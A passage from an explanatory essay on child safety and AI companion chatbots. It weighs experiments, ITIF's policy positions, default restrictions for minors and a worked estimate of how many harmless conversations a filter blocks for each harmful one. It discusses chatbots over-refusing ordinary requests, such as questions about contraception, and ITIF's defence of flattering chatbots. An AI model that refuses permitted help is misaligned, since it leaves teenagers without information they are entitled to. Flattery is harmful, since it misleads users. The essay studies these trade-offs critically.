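This does not settle the matter, because the researchers would be watching the second group keep using something they suspect is harmful. That is defensible only while there is real doubt about whether the feature does harm, and only if the company would otherwise have left it on for everyone. Unprompted messages might meet these conditions, but sexual role play with minors would not, because a company that found it on its service should switch it off immediately for all minors.

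Removing a feature can also hurt, because a teenager who relies on a companion chatbot may feel abandoned when it stops writing. The researchers should therefore reduce the messages gradually and agree in advance when to stop the study. They would normally need a parent's permission as well as the teenager's agreement. But some teenagers tell chatbots what they hide from their parents, so parents should not see their children's answers except in an emergency. Requiring a parent's permission would also exclude children with inattentive parents, and these children may be the most at risk. Before starting, the researchers would also need a plan for responding if a child reveals abuse.

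### Acting before the evidence exists

Companies and lawmakers are already acting without such studies. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will restrict practical information about weapons for users under 18 and publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

ITIF warns that lawmakers who act hastily may destroy benefits that nobody has yet measured. It opposes laws that would ban minors from chatbots, restrict content or set time limits. It supports some immediate measures, including crisis referrals for suicidal children and a setting on a child's device that tells apps the user is underage. It also wants Congress to fund more research. Its best argument is that a child who loses a chatbot may have nobody else to ask, because shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans.

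ITIF asks for less evidence of benefit than of harm. It assumes the "crucial benefits" of round-the-clock support, and it defends flattering chatbots partly by saying that users prefer them, which does not show that flattery is good for anybody. It also uses a form of the availability argument, reasoning that because people are free to look up medical or legal information online, they should be free to have a chatbot summarise it. That reasoning is fair for information, but it does not help to justify a chatbot that acts as a child's girlfriend.

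A Utah law that ITIF praises requires developers of mental health chatbots to test that their product poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed professional. This baseline is clearer than a general duty to prevent harm, although it holds chatbots to a high standard in towns with no therapist.

Jiao and colleagues would restrict more, with intimate role play, realistic editing of real people's photos, voice cloning and companion-style emotional language all switched off by default for minors. A fixed rule makes sense when the possible harm is severe and the benefit is small. Severe harms are often too rare for an experiment to detect, so waiting for proof could mean waiting indefinitely, and little is lost if the rule turns out to be unnecessary. Sexual role play with children and fake nudes of classmates both meet these conditions. The case is weaker for the other features, since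 many edits of real photos are harmless and some teenagers find a warm tone comforting. For those features, it would be worth waiting for the results of an experiment.

One can estimate the effect of over-restriction by counting the harmless conversations a filter blocks for each harmful one it prevents. Suppose teenagers have ten million conversations with a chatbot in a month, and one in 1,000 turns harmful. A filter that blocks 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly blocks 1% of the others stops 9,000 harmful conversations and 99,900 harmless ones, or about 11 harmless ones for each harmful one. If in half of the 9,000 cases the teenager finds something equally harmful elsewhere, the filter prevents only 4,500 harmful episodes and blocks about 22 harmless conversations for each. That trade-off may be good if the filter stops sexual role play with children and the harmless conversations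 are romantic stories, but it is bad if the filter stops mildly crude jokes and the harmless conversations are questions about contraception.

This sum leaves out other harms. ITIF objects to a bill that would make companies keep logs of children's conversations, because some parents do not have their child's interests at heart. Egal and Taskin give a similar reason for not rushing to build a detector for signs of abuse. Children often say things like "my dad yelled at me", and a filter that reported every such remark would send many innocent families to child-protection services. If the company alerted a parent instead, that parent might be the abuser.

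Developers can sometimes reduce harm and unnecessary refusals at the same time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. But a count of refusals does not show what users did next. The planned Community Safety Report would be more useful if OpenAI followed a sample of consenting adults after a refusal and published how many gave up, how many asked someone they knew and how many went to another chatbot.
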